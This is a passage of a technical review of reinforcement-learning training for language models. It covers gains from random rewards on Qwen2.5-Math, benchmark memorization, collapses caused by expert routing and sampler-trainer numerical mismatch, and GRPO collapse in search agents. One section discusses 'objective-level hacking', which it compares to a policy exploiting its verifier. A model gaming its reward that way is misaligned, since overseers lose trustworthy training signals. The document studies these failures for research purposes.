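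Even with an average of zero, individual runs can drift up or down by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues therefore used random rewards to test training algorithms on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Accuracy stayed flat with RLoo and REBEL, which don't use clipping. With GRPO, accuracy rose under one random seed and fell under another, and it also changed considerably with PPO. They then tested GRPO without a language model, on a choice between two equally good options, and it favored whichever option was more likely at the start. This suggests that the algorithm itself is biased, but the conflicting results across seeds also show that one successful run is weak evidence.

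### How clipping could favor existing habits

Shao and colleagues trace the bias to clipping, which at ε = 0.2 removes the push on a token once its probability has moved more than 20% in the direction of that push. With random rewards, this has three effects:

- While the probability is within 20% of its starting value, upward and downward pushes cancel on average.
- If it rises further, only downward pushes remain, so the average update lowers it.
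- If it falls further, only upward pushes remain, so the average update raises it.

For most tokens, clipping resists both increases and decreases in probability. If a token's probability is 0.02, clipping resists moves above 0.024 or below 0.016. But if it is 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping resists only a fall below 0.68. Over many batches, likely tokens should therefore become more likely, and the policy should produce its most common behaviors more often.

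One such habit of Qwen2.5-Math-7B is to write Python code and then write the output itself, since the code is never run. Before training, 65% of its responses did this, and training with random rewards raised the share to 95.6%. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without it. If every response had used code and accuracy with code had stayed the same, the score would have risen by 11.5 points, about half of the actual gain.

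Shao and colleagues tested this more directly by making the untrained model start with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. This could explain why amplifying existing habits helps one model and not another. It also explains the contrast with the decimal sums in the previous section, where models that learned to write "python" could solve almost none of the problems.

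Habits other than writing code also contribute to the gains. The format reward, which required a boxed answer, no longer raised scores when it also ruled out Python. But training on incorrect labels raised MATH-500 scores just as much when the reward ruled out Python. Shao and colleagues suggest that the model may also have learned to repeat itself less.

To test the role of clipping, the researchers removed it from the loss in some runs. In others, they made only one update per batch, so that clipping never took effect. Averaged over seeds, neither version improved meaningfully, whereas runs with clipping improved consistently. However, the single-update runs made only an eighth as many updates, so they had less opportunity to change. The runs without clipping in the loss varied widely, and some reached high accuracy, so clipping is not necessary for an improvement, although it may make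 one more likely.

### The reply that the bias is too small

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with the same model, training data and main settings, and got nearly the opposite result. Runs without clipping often improved, while runs with clipping could decline. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens at any point in training.

They also derived a bound on the size of the effect. For each response, they compared the unclipped objective with the correction that the upper clipping limit makes to it. With realistic settings, the average absolute value of the unclipped objective was at least 17 times that of the correction. They concluded that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal.

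The ratio alone does not establish this. With random rewards, the unclipped part changes direction from update to update, so its total grows roughly with the square root of the number of updates, while the total effect of a constant bias grows in proportion to that number. A bias one seventeenth as large would match the unclipped part after about 17² = 289 updates, and the runs in *Spurious Rewards* had 2,400 (300 steps of eight updates each). The true bias could be much smaller, since 17 is only a lower bound on the ratio. The stronger objection to the clipping explanation is that models improved without clipping.

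Chen and colleagues find that entropy in Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell with clipping and rose without it, and that accuracy could improve in either case. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes the fall to the upper clipping limit and finds that the lower limit raises entropy.

Clipping also keeps updates from becoming too large. Without clipping, random rewards raised R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on a stronger model's reasoning, from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps. Around step 150, the model's gradients exploded and its accuracy dropped sharply.

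The two groups' conflicting results remain unexplained, but the prompt may be one reason. Chen and colleagues used the verl library's standard prompt, and Shao and colleagues had found this model very sensitive to prompt wording. Even irrelevant placeholder text could raise its score before training.

### Test questions in the pretraining data

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose that random rewards help Qwen recall answers from its pretraining data. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the question exactly in 54.60% of cases, compared with 3.80% for Llama3.1-8B. It also answered 53.6% of these incomplete questions correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On a version of LiveMathBench released after Qwen2.5, neither model completed any question exactly, and Qwen answered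 2.0% correctly.

This is strong evidence that Qwen had seen much of the test. To find out whether memorization caused the gains, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic expressions with five or ten steps, which no model could have memorized. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them and tested it on 300 others. The model improved steadily with correct rewards. With random rewards, training was unstable and produced at most small gains on the five-step problems, which faded on the ten-step ones. Rewarding only wrong answers made performance collapse.

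The lack of a gain on these problems fits the memory explanation but doesn't prove it, because the experiment did more than remove memorized questions. Long expressions with decimal answers also differ from competition problems in difficulty and in the habits that help solve them, and the correct reward gave partial credit for near misses.

The memorization and clipping explanations are also compatible. Wu and colleagues argue that clipping favors the tokens of a memorized answer because they already have high probability, and that it helps less on the ten-step arithmetic problems, where token probabilities are typically near 0.5. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that spurious rewards make Qwen2.5 retrieve memorized answers instead of reasoning.

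A low starting score may also have exaggerated the gains. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's chat template, the standard markup around a user's message, greatly lowers the untrained model's score. Much of the apparent gain only restored what the model could do without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related criticism, comparing the starting scores in several papers with those in official releases and standardized evaluations. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* objected that a better test setup might raise scores equally before and after training. Testing each model before and after training in the same improved setup would settle this.

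### Model strength

Chen and colleagues instead emphasize how good the model already is. Random rewards raised the scores of R1-Distill-Llama-8B and the larger QwQ-32B, but the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve as much. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved when they trained it on DeepScaleR, but its accuracy fluctuated with little improvement when they trained it on harder AIME problems.

These results show that contamination does not guarantee a gain, since the 1.5-billion-parameter model was probably contaminated too. They do not show that a gain can occur without contamination, because Chen and colleagues themselves report that both the original Llama model and the teacher behind R1-Distill-Llama-8B show contamination on MATH-500.

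Their theory measures how much reward the right responses lose when a coin toss replaces the verifier. If n of G responses are right, the expected loss is

n(G − n)/G.

For 16 responses, this is 4.0 when eight are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct. The variance shrinks in the same proportion, which fits their observation that accuracy fluctuates less in models that start near 70% than in models that start near 50%.

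The formula does not explain why accuracy rises. The expected loss equals the entire advantage that right responses would have had with a correct verifier, so the average push toward them is still zero. The formula is also symmetric, so it gives 1.75 for a model with only two right responses too. A stronger model may train less erratically on random rewards, but something else must make its accuracy rise.

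*Mirage or Method?* (2025) finds that whether surprising results, such as gains from spurious rewards, occur on a task depends on how often the model solves that task's problems at least once in several attempts. Llama, for example, benefited on two kinds of logic puzzle although it almost never wrote code, so the effect is not limited to Qwen or to its coding habit.

### Random rewards at different stages of pretraining

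In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), Mao, Yu and colleagues studied two versions of OLMo 2 7B saved at different stages of its original training. One came from the end of general pretraining. The other had trained on 5 billion more tokens from a mixture with more high-quality and task-focused text. They tested both versions on newly generated arithmetic problems, so the models could not have memorized the questions.

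Each version wrote a set of responses, and both versions then trained on each set with identical random rewards, so differences between the versions could not come from the responses or from chance differences in the rewards. Each row of the table summarizes 16 runs, with accuracy in percent.

| Responses written by | Version trained | Starting accuracy | Mean gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
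| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5 | +0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5 | +4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5 | +2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later version | Later | 13.5 | +13.7 | 57.0 |

The rise to 80% is weak evidence about a typical run. It accounts for about 66 of the 72 points that the 16 runs in that row gained in total, so the other 15 gained about 0.4 points each on average. The gain of 13.7 points in the last row is better evidence, because no single run could account for most of it. Picking out the best run also requires correct answers, which random rewards don't use.

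In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem. In the best of 32 runs, the score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, no run exceeded 23%. The instruction may have helped the model practice general habits, such as reasoning in steps and giving its answer in the required format.

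These results show that memorized test questions cannot explain the gains on new problems. Two versions also learned differently from the same responses, so response quality cannot explain the difference between them. Clipping may still contribute, but its effect depends on what the model has already learned. Mao and colleagues argue that random updates can make a partly learned skill easier to use. Their argument describes when gains are possible, but it explains less well why gains should outnumber losses.

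Gupta and Joshi still consider the cause an open question. The original version of *Spurious Rewards* left the exact mechanism to future work, but the February 2026 revision gives clipping as the explanation. The revision also says that the gains from random rewards do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

### Consequences for studies of noisy rewards

Scores on an old benchmark can rise even when the reward is uninformative. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, correct rewards beat random ones by only 7.7 points. A noisy verifier that produced a gain of 25 points over the untrained model would seem to preserve 86% of the benefit of correct rewards, but only 47% if the benefit is measured relative to random rewards. Variation between seeds could make even the 47% figure unreliable.

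The same problem affects methods that train with few or no labels. Shao and colleagues tested one that rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority answer and another that trains on a single example. Both consistently improved Qwen models but, with few exceptions, did not improve other model families.

Some of the random-flip experiments described earlier avoid this problem because they include runs with J = 0. In those runs, the Qwen models trained by Rad and colleagues and by Lv and colleagues learned little or nothing, so most of their improvement at positive J depended on the information in the reward.

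## Collapse in mixture-of-experts models and mismatched software

A run can collapse even when the verifier grades every answer correctly. GRPO's importance ratios are meant to measure how far training has moved each token's probability, but two other effects can also change them, and either can cause a collapse. In mixture-of-experts models, a small update can route a token through different experts. In most large training systems, one program samples the rollouts and another trains on them, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities from the same weights.

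### When an update changes the experts

In a dense language model, every token passes through all the weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model used in most of the mixture-of-experts experiments below, has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, so it takes much less computation to run than a dense model of the same size.

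The router scores each expert and selects the highest-scoring ones, so a tiny change in scores can change which experts it selects. Suppose it selects the top eight, and the eighth and ninth experts score 0.0501 and 0.0500. Lowering the eighth score or raising the ninth by 0.0002 swaps them, and the token then passes through different weights.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team (2025) found in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that a single update to the 48-layer Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base changed about 10% of the experts chosen for the same rollout. The importance ratio then compares probabilities from two partly different networks. A ratio of 1.5 normally means that training has made a token more likely, but here it may only mean that different experts processed the token. The ratios fluctuated drastically, and GRPO failed to converge properly.

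The team's first remedy, Routing Replay, records which experts processed each token under the old policy and makes the current policy use the same ones when calculating the ratio. With it, GRPO converged. But storing the routes takes extra memory and communication, and reusing them may limit what the model can learn.

### One ratio for the whole response

Zheng and colleagues then replaced the token ratios altogether. Their algorithm, Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), uses one ratio per response, on the grounds that the reward also applies to the whole response. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so the ratio for a response of T tokens is the product of the token ratios w₁ to w_T. Small changes multiply quickly in such a product. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.001, the product is 2.72. GSPO therefore takes the T-th root:

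s = (w₁ × w₂ × … × w_T)^(1/T) = exp( (1/T) Σₜ log wₜ )

The ratio s is the geometric mean of the response's token ratios. GSPO multiplies the response's advantage by s, and clips the whole response if s moves too far in the direction of the update. Because s stays very close to 1, the clipping limits have to be much tighter than GRPO's. Zheng and colleagues allowed a range of 0.9997 to 1.0004 for GSPO and 0.8 to 1.27 for GRPO.

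With those limits, the two algorithms treat a right response of 1,000 tokens quite differently:

| Token ratios | Effect of clipping in GRPO | s | Effect of clipping in GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 1.4, the rest at 1 | Drops one token | 1.00034 | Keeps the response |
| One at 1.4, one at 0.7, the rest at 1 | Drops the token at 1.4 | 0.99998 | Keeps the response |
| All at 1.001 | Keeps every token | 1.00100 | Drops the response |

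Switching experts tends to produce a few ratios far above or below 1, as in the second row, and these largely cancel in the mean. Unlike GRPO, GSPO responds to small shifts in the same direction across the whole response.

The difference is larger for wrong responses. When the advantage is negative, GRPO's clipping does not cap high ratios, so a token with a ratio of 20 gets 20 times the usual penalty. If that token were in a 1,000-token response whose other ratios were all 1, GSPO would multiply every token's penalty by only 1.003.

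Zheng and colleagues compared GSPO with GRPO on a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, with four updates per batch. GSPO trained steadily without Routing Replay. For the same compute, it reached higher training rewards than GRPO with Routing Replay, and higher scores on AIME 2024 and two programming benchmarks. GSPO did better even though it clipped about 100 times as large a share of tokens as GRPO, which Zheng and colleagues take as a sign that GRPO's token-level gradients are mostly noise. The Qwen team then used GSPO for its latest Qwen3 models.

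The theory behind GSPO is less convincing than its results. Zheng and colleagues argue that a token ratio cannot correct for a change of policy because it rests on a single sampled token. But an importance weight is correct on average even for one sample, and GSPO also has only one sample of each response. A better objection is that each token ratio corrects for the choice of one token and ignores the tokens before it. GSPO does not fully correct for these either, because it takes the T-th root of the response's ratio. In the last row of the table, the exact weight would be 2.72, but GSPO uses 1.001. GSPO seems to work mainly because it weights all the tokens in a response equally and discards responses that have drifted.

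Plain GRPO can work on very large models. It was the most stable of three methods in the trillion-parameter comparison described earlier. *Ring-Zero* attributes stable training on long responses at this scale partly to context parallelism, which splits a long text across several processors. The resulting Ring-2.5-1T-Zero learned much faster than smaller models trained the same way. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the Qwen team's trouble. When ratios spike in a mixture-of-experts model, Verma recommends first checking the largest ratio, how evenly the router spreads its choices, and how many tokens each expert receives.

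### Why two programs disagree about the same weights

Generating long responses takes a lot of compute, so developers sample them with an inference engine built for speed, such as vLLM or SGLang. A separate training engine, such as FSDP or Megatron, calculates the gradients. Before each round of sampling, the software copies the current weights from the training engine to the inference engine. The two engines implement the same mathematics, but they may add numbers in a different order, which can change the result because computers round.

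Most developers train in BF16, a 16-bit number format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Suppose an engine adds 1, 0.003 and 0.003, rounding after each step. If it starts with 1 + 0.003, the result rounds to 1, and adding the second 0.003 gives 1 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.006, and 1 + 0.006 rounds up to 1.0078. A model performs billions of such additions per token, and even the batch size can change their order.

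Most of the resulting differences are tiny, but some are large. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared vLLM and FSDP on a dense 32-billion-parameter model with identical weights. For some tokens, vLLM gave a probability of 1 and FSDP gave a probability of 0. In mixture-of-experts models, rounding can also change the router's choice, so the two engines send the same token to different experts. Compressing the sampler's weights to make it faster adds to the problem, and Verma describes a case where this changed which experts were chosen in the middle of a rollout.

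Yao and colleagues point out that this training-inference mismatch makes the training off-policy. The basic formulas of reinforcement learning assume that the policy being updated also produced the responses. Here the responses come from the sampler's distribution, but the update follows the gradient of the trainer's distribution. The average update is therefore biased, even with only one update per batch.

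Ordinary GRPO code tends to hide the mismatch between the sampler's and the trainer's probabilities. The importance ratio divides by the token's probability under the old policy, which the trainer usually recomputes instead of taking from the sampler. The ratio then leaves out the mismatch, so clipping cannot respond to it. At the first update, for example, the ratio is exactly 1 whatever probability the sampler used.

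Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a second problem, the "deployment gap", in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*. Training improves the policy as the trainer calculates it, but users get their answers from an inference engine, and the best weights for one may not be the best for the other.

### Runs that collapsed with correct marks

*When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes four failed GRPO runs to train Qwen3-14B-Base, a dense model, to use tools. Each step used 1,024 rollouts. The reward rose for a while, then the gradients exploded and the runs collapsed. Standard fixes did not help. Because even the runs with one update per batch failed, Liu and colleagues suspected that the cause was the software underneath the algorithm. Four failures were not enough to establish this, and a later revision of their post limits its claims to the runs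 that support them.

A ByteDance study, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), provides stronger evidence by removing the mismatch and changing nothing else. Its sampler, VeXact, matches the trainer's probabilities to the last bit by using the same model code and adding numbers in a fixed order. The study first compared VeXact with vLLM under REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method that makes one update per batch without clipping.

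On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the run with vLLM improved until about step 280 and then got worse. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The run with VeXact kept improving, reaching a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME 2024 score of 0.534. Both runs used the same verifier, data and algorithm, so neither verifier errors nor the choice of algorithm can explain the difference. A dense model with 1.7 billion parameters showed a similar contrast, so the problem is not limited to mixture-of-experts models.

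The study then trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO. With VeXact, the training reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM and recomputed probabilities, it fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to almost zero soon after step 1,650. This shows that a reward curve can recover while the cause of the drop remains. VeXact also remained stable with two other random seeds and in a comparison with vLLM on a Llama model.

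Taking the old probabilities directly from the sampler, instead of recomputing them, did not keep the reward from falling either, though it fell to about 0.4 rather than to zero. The study's explanation is that the optimizer still adjusts the trainer's version of the policy, and some of these adjustments do not carry over to the sampler. In the first ten steps of a run on GSM8K, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction from their advantage, compared with none when using VeXact. The zero is surprising because all tokens share the same weights and an update for one often moves others, so this check may be weaker evidence about the mismatch than the reward curves.

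A collapse can also come much sooner. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) cites a run in which Fireworks, a company that hosts AI models, trained GLM-5.2. Clipping discarded about 45% of the tokens and the reward collapsed around step 20, although the average divergence between the two engines was only about 0.013. A version with bit-identical engines had no clipped tokens and stayed stable.

### Warning signs

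Qi and colleagues found that every method that collapsed in their experiments first showed a growing mismatch, with some tokens having a probability near 1 in one engine and near 0 in the other. In stable runs, the mismatch stayed bounded. Developers can measure the mismatch by comparing the probabilities the sampler recorded with those the trainer calculates for the same tokens and weights.

In the ByteDance study, KL estimates stayed almost flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling. Those estimates compared the trainer's current policy with the trainer's own recomputed version of the old one, so they left out the sampler's probabilities. The estimates rose noticeably when they used the sampler's probabilities instead. A KL curve from standard GRPO code may therefore look healthy in a run that is failing because of the mismatch.

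Averages can also hide the most harmful tokens. In the 1.7-billion-parameter GRPO experiment, the mean difference in log-probability per batch was small, but the largest was close to 1.0, a factor of 2.7 in probability. The distortion also depended on the sign of the advantage. With recomputed probabilities, it affected tokens in wrong responses more than those in right ones. Plotting the two groups separately can show the distortion before an overall average does.

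Gradients are a less reliable signal. They exploded in Liu and colleagues' runs, but in the GRPO run that recomputed the old probabilities, the reward began to fall well before any gradient spike. When the sampler supplied those probabilities instead, the reward fell without a comparably large spike in the loss.

### Correcting the update

The standard correction for off-policy data multiplies each token's update by the trainer's probability for that token divided by the sampler's. If the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.10 and the trainer gives it 0.30, the token gets a weight of 3, because the sampler produced it a third as often as the trainer's policy would have. Yao and colleagues cap this weight at a fixed maximum so that a few tokens with extreme weights cannot dominate the update. Their workshop paper, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, reports that this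 method, called truncated importance sampling, stabilized training even when the sampler used heavily compressed model weights.

Qi and colleagues tested how long such corrections hold. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model 1,460 problems from MATH that it had initially solved in 20% to 80% of attempts. Because the model could already solve each problem some of the time, a sound training method should eventually raise its accuracy on them to almost 100%. They trained the model with two software libraries, verl and Oat.

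| Training method | Peak training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO in BF16 | 73% in verl, 84% in Oat | Collapsed |
| With capped token weights | 82% in verl, 88% in Oat | Collapsed later |
| With response weights, extreme responses dropped | 95% | Stable but slow |
| FP16 instead of BF16 | 99% | Stable |

The GRPO runs used the Dr. GRPO variant. GSPO lasted longer than GRPO with capped token weights, even though GSPO does not use the sampler's probabilities. In verl, however, GSPO's gradient became undefined after 1,200 steps and learning stopped.

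A capped token weight leaves part of the bias because it doesn't correct for the part of the weight above the cap or for differences in earlier tokens. Weighting whole responses removes more of the bias but makes the updates noisier. Suppose the two engines' log-probabilities differ by 0.02 per token on average, independently and in either direction. Over 8,000 tokens, the typical difference grows to 0.02 × √8000 = 1.8, so response weights of 6 or ⅙ would be common and a few responses would dominate each batch. Li and Liu (2025) describe bias and noise as separate ways to fail, since bias pushes the optimizer toward the wrong solution and noise can stall it.

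In the ByteDance study, capping token weights and also rejecting responses with a large accumulated mismatch worked best, producing a reward curve close to VeXact's. For rejecting responses, a ratio that measured the disagreement between the engines worked better than one that measured how far the current policy had moved from the sampler's. But the researchers could tell which settings were right only because they had an exact run for comparison. A developer without one has to set the thresholds by trial and error.

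All these corrections increase the compute needed for training. Qi and colleagues estimate that the extra pass through the model adds about 25%, and dropping responses wastes the compute used to generate them.

A smaller learning rate may also help. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the size of the mismatch depends on how training has changed the weights, so it is not a fixed property of the hardware. Smaller updates suppressed the mismatch, and the paper therefore recommends lowering the learning rate on a schedule.

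### Making the numbers agree

Qi and colleagues instead change the number format. FP16 has 16 bits, like BF16, but uses three more of them for precision, so its steps are eight times finer. In the sum above, both orders of addition give about 1.0059 in FP16. Over whole responses, the mismatch was about 24 times smaller than in BF16. That would reduce the typical difference of 1.8 in the earlier example to 0.075, and most response weights would stay within 8% of 1.

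The methods that had performed differently in BF16 gave almost the same results in FP16, and even the uncorrected form of GRPO trained well. FP16 also made training more stable on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with three algorithms. A 3-billion-parameter model derived from Llama became unstable after about 150 steps in BF16 but continued to train smoothly in FP16.

The benefit comes from closer agreement between the engines, not from better answers during sampling. Before any training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.9% on AIME 2024 in BF16, 30.9% in FP16 and 28.4% in the more precise 32-bit format, FP32. Using FP32 only in the sampler stabilized BF16 training, but sampling took nearly three times as long. The reverse combination can fail even on a trivial task. Dirhoussi, Gallouédec and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small model for writing shorter responses, with the trainer at its default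 FP32 setting and the sampler in BF16. The two did not agree, and training did not converge.

Developers abandoned FP16 because of its narrow range. Its largest number is about 66,000, compared with more than 10³⁸ for BF16, so large values can overflow. Small gradients can also round to zero, though rescaling the loss usually prevents this. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that overflow could be harder to manage in extremely large models, and they still saw occasional numerical spikes in verl.

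Bit-exact software removes the mismatch without a more precise number format, because the sampler and trainer then make the same rounding errors. The vLLM and TorchTitan teams demonstrated such a run on Qwen3-1.7B in vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* and released the code. Bit-exact software is slower, because an engine that must always add in the same order cannot choose the fastest method for each batch. It also takes more engineering when the sampler and trainer split a model across processors in different ways, a problem that *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026) addresses.

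Even with exact arithmetic, asynchronous training remains a source of off-policy data, because the sampler keeps generating with older weights while the trainer updates them, so that neither has to wait. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds that these stale rollouts produce some extreme importance weights, which let a few responses dominate the updates. The ByteDance study cites evidence that clipping can handle staleness but not numerical mismatch, so the two may need different remedies. REINFORCE Zero, which Hu, Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA introduced in November 2026, both aligns the two engines' calculations and uses importance sampling for asynchronous training. This combination makes sense because once the engines' calculations match, the importance weights reflect only real changes in the policy.

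Another approach, score centering, accepts both kinds of difference and removes one of their effects. When a policy learns from its own samples, adding the same constant to every reward has no effect on the average update, because the probabilities of all responses cannot rise at once. When the samples come from a different distribution, the constant no longer cancels and pushes the policy in an arbitrary direction. Score centering subtracts this push. Bai, Ye and colleagues (2026) find in *Regularized Score Centering* that centering greatly reduces the extreme gradients that full importance weights produce, but can still fail when the policy moves far from the one that sampled the data. They add a KL penalty that keeps the two policies close, and test the combination on dense and mixture-of-experts models.

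### Does training make the mismatch grow?

The mismatch often grows until the run collapses, even though rounding errors might be expected to stay about the same size because the software copies the weights to the sampler at every step. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) propose in *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* that a flaw in the training objective drives this growth.

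Let X be a token's contribution to GRPO's objective, and let ρ be the trainer's probability for the token divided by the sampler's. The objective should average X over the trainer's distribution, but the samples come from the sampler's. Converting one average into the other means multiplying by 1/ρ, whose own average is 1. The result is

actual objective ≈ intended objective + Cov(X, 1/ρ)

where Cov is the covariance. The extra term is positive when tokens that contribute more to the objective are also those that the sampler favors more than the trainer does. Dong and colleagues call the pursuit of this term objective-level hacking, by analogy with a policy that exploits its verifier. Here the policy gains from an error in how the software weights tokens, and no mark has to be wrong.

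The formula shows that the update is biased, but not that the bias makes the engines disagree more. Because ρ is fixed during an update, the optimizer does not directly push it up or down. The claim that the bias increases disagreement is based on three sets of experiments with Qwen3-30B-A3B.

In the first, Dong and colleagues added capped token weights to GRPO, which correct the bias in the objective without changing either engine. The mismatch grew more slowly, entropy also fell more slowly, and validation scores improved. This fits the theory, although the mismatch still grew somewhat.

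The second set varied GRPO's clipping. Clipping also distorts the objective, because it sets the weight of some tokens to zero. With an upper limit of 1.20, the mismatch grew faster than with 1.24 or 1.28. GSPO showed no such growth, although it clipped 9% to 15% of its responses while GRPO clipped less than 0.4% of its tokens. The amount of clipping alone therefore doesn't explain the growth, which Dong and colleagues attribute to the unequal treatment of tokens within a response.

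The third set is the most informative because it creates the problem in a stable run. Dong and colleagues started from GSPO and gave extra weight to every token with a probability below 0.1. Even 20% more weight made the mismatch grow, and doubling or tripling it made the mismatch grow faster. The model's performance then fell and did not recover. Giving these tokens less weight also made the mismatch grow, so larger updates to low-probability tokens cannot be the whole explanation. The mismatch did not grow abnormally when the researchers multiplied token weights by random numbers averaging 1, which shows that the damage came from a persistent bias in the weights rather than from random noise.

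Dong and colleagues suggest that the process reinforces itself. The engines disagree most about improbable tokens, so the bias falls mainly on these, and the bias grows with the mismatch. This would explain why collapses are so hard to reverse. Like Zheng and colleagues, they found that returning to an earlier checkpoint did not prevent another collapse, perhaps because the weights had already moved to a region where the engines disagree more.

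The experiments support the claim that unequal token weights can destabilize this model. They do not establish that the growing mismatch causes the loss of performance, because changing the weights of rare tokens also changes what the policy learns, which could harm both performance and numerical agreement. Dong and colleagues say that the choice of model, data, sampler and hardware may each cause other kinds of instability. They used A100 processors, which they describe as relatively imprecise.

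The VeXact results are evidence that unequal token weights alone are not enough to cause collapse. GRPO with token-level clipping stayed stable on a dense model when the engines agreed exactly, although clipping treated tokens as unequally as before. But on the mixture-of-experts model, the study used VeXact only with REINFORCE, which has no clipping. Repeating the third set of experiments with a bit-exact sampler would distinguish between the two explanations. The mismatch would be zero, so if performance still fell, the growing mismatch in the original runs could only be a symptom.

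## Search agents whose reward falls before training collapses

A search agent writes reasoning and a query, a search engine returns passages, and the agent then searches again or answers. Developers often train such agents with a single reward for the final answer, so GRPO gives a good first query the same advantage as a mistake in the final answer. Search-R1 (Jin et al., 2025) trains Qwen2.5 models this way. Its GRPO runs collapsed abruptly, as did those of two similar systems, SimpleTIR and ZeroSearch, while PPO was steadier.

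Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, repeated the Search-R1 training with base and instruction-tuned models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. The agents searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and got three passages per query. Each question had five rollouts, and the loss excluded the retrieved passages because the policy had not generated them. With GRPO, the reward of all four models dropped to zero within 300 steps.

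PPO trained more steadily but did not always produce a better agent. In Search-R1, the best GRPO checkpoint from before the collapse averaged about 1 point higher than PPO across seven question-answering benchmarks for three of the models, but 8 points lower for the 7-billion-parameter base model.

### How penalizing wrong responses weakens right ones

Deng and colleagues blame the collapse on lazy likelihood displacement. The term describes updates that ought to make right responses more likely but leave their probability unchanged or even lower it. To detect it, they take a right response y and calculate

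Δ = ln π_new(y) − ln π_old(y)

where π_old(y) and π_new(y) are its probabilities before and after the update. Displacement occurs when Δ is close to zero or negative.

One of their examples is a question about who won the 2015 grand final of Australia's National Rugby League. Two rollouts sent almost the same query and got the same passages. One answered "North Queensland Cowboys", which the verifier marked right, and the other answered "North Queensland", which it marked wrong. GRPO therefore rewarded the query in one rollout and penalized nearly the same query in the other. A more lenient verifier might have accepted both answers.

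Opposite pushes on the same text are not always harmful. In a group of five with two right responses, each right one has an advantage of +1.22 and each wrong one −0.82. If all five contain the same query, the pushes on it cancel. The query becomes less likely only if the wrong responses push it down more than the right ones push it up, which can happen because improbable text produces larger updates. The push on a token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is its probability, so a token at 0.1 gets nine times the push of a token at 0.9. A wrong response made of improbable tokens can therefore have a larger effect than a right response made of probable ones.

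The penalty can also spread to text that is only similar. A language model predicts each token from a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the text so far. When a right and a wrong response have similar hidden states, an update that lowers one tends to lower the other. Deng and colleagues prove that a right response gains less likelihood, and may lose some, as the following difference grows (the weights in front of the two sums are left out here):

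Σ α⟨h, h⁻⟩ − Σ α⟨h, h⁺⟩

Here h is a hidden state in the correct response, h⁻ is a hidden state in one of the group's wrong responses, and h⁺ is a hidden state in one of its correct responses. The product ⟨h, h⁻⟩ measures how similar h and h⁻ are, and α measures how similar the model's prediction errors are at the two positions. Longer wrong responses add more terms to the first sum. The theorem gives the condition for displacement but does not show that training will meet it.

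Search makes the condition easier to meet. Deng and colleagues measured the share of wrong responses whose first query retrieved the same documents as a correct response to the same question. This share started low and reached about 60% by step 140, so GRPO was increasingly penalizing good queries. Retrieved passages also differ from what the model would write itself, and the model assigned lower probability to its own next words as it read more of these passages.

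### From falling likelihood to exploding gradients

Deng and colleagues divide a typical run into three phases. At first, the reward rises while the likelihood of correct responses stays flat. From about step 60 to step 120, the likelihood slowly declines, although the reward is still rising and the gradients look normal. After step 120, the likelihood drops sharply and the gradients grow. The reward starts to fall before the gradients explode and training collapses.

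They explain the acceleration as a feedback loop. Lower likelihood means larger prediction errors, which produce larger gradients and reduce likelihood further. Entropy rose slowly and then sharply, while response length and the frequency of valid searches barely changed. Eventually the policy produced nonsense. Asked for the main character of *Green Eggs and Ham*, it generated a long string of unrelated words, failed to make a valid search, tried again and answered wrongly. Such a response is long and improbable, so it adds many large penalties to the update.

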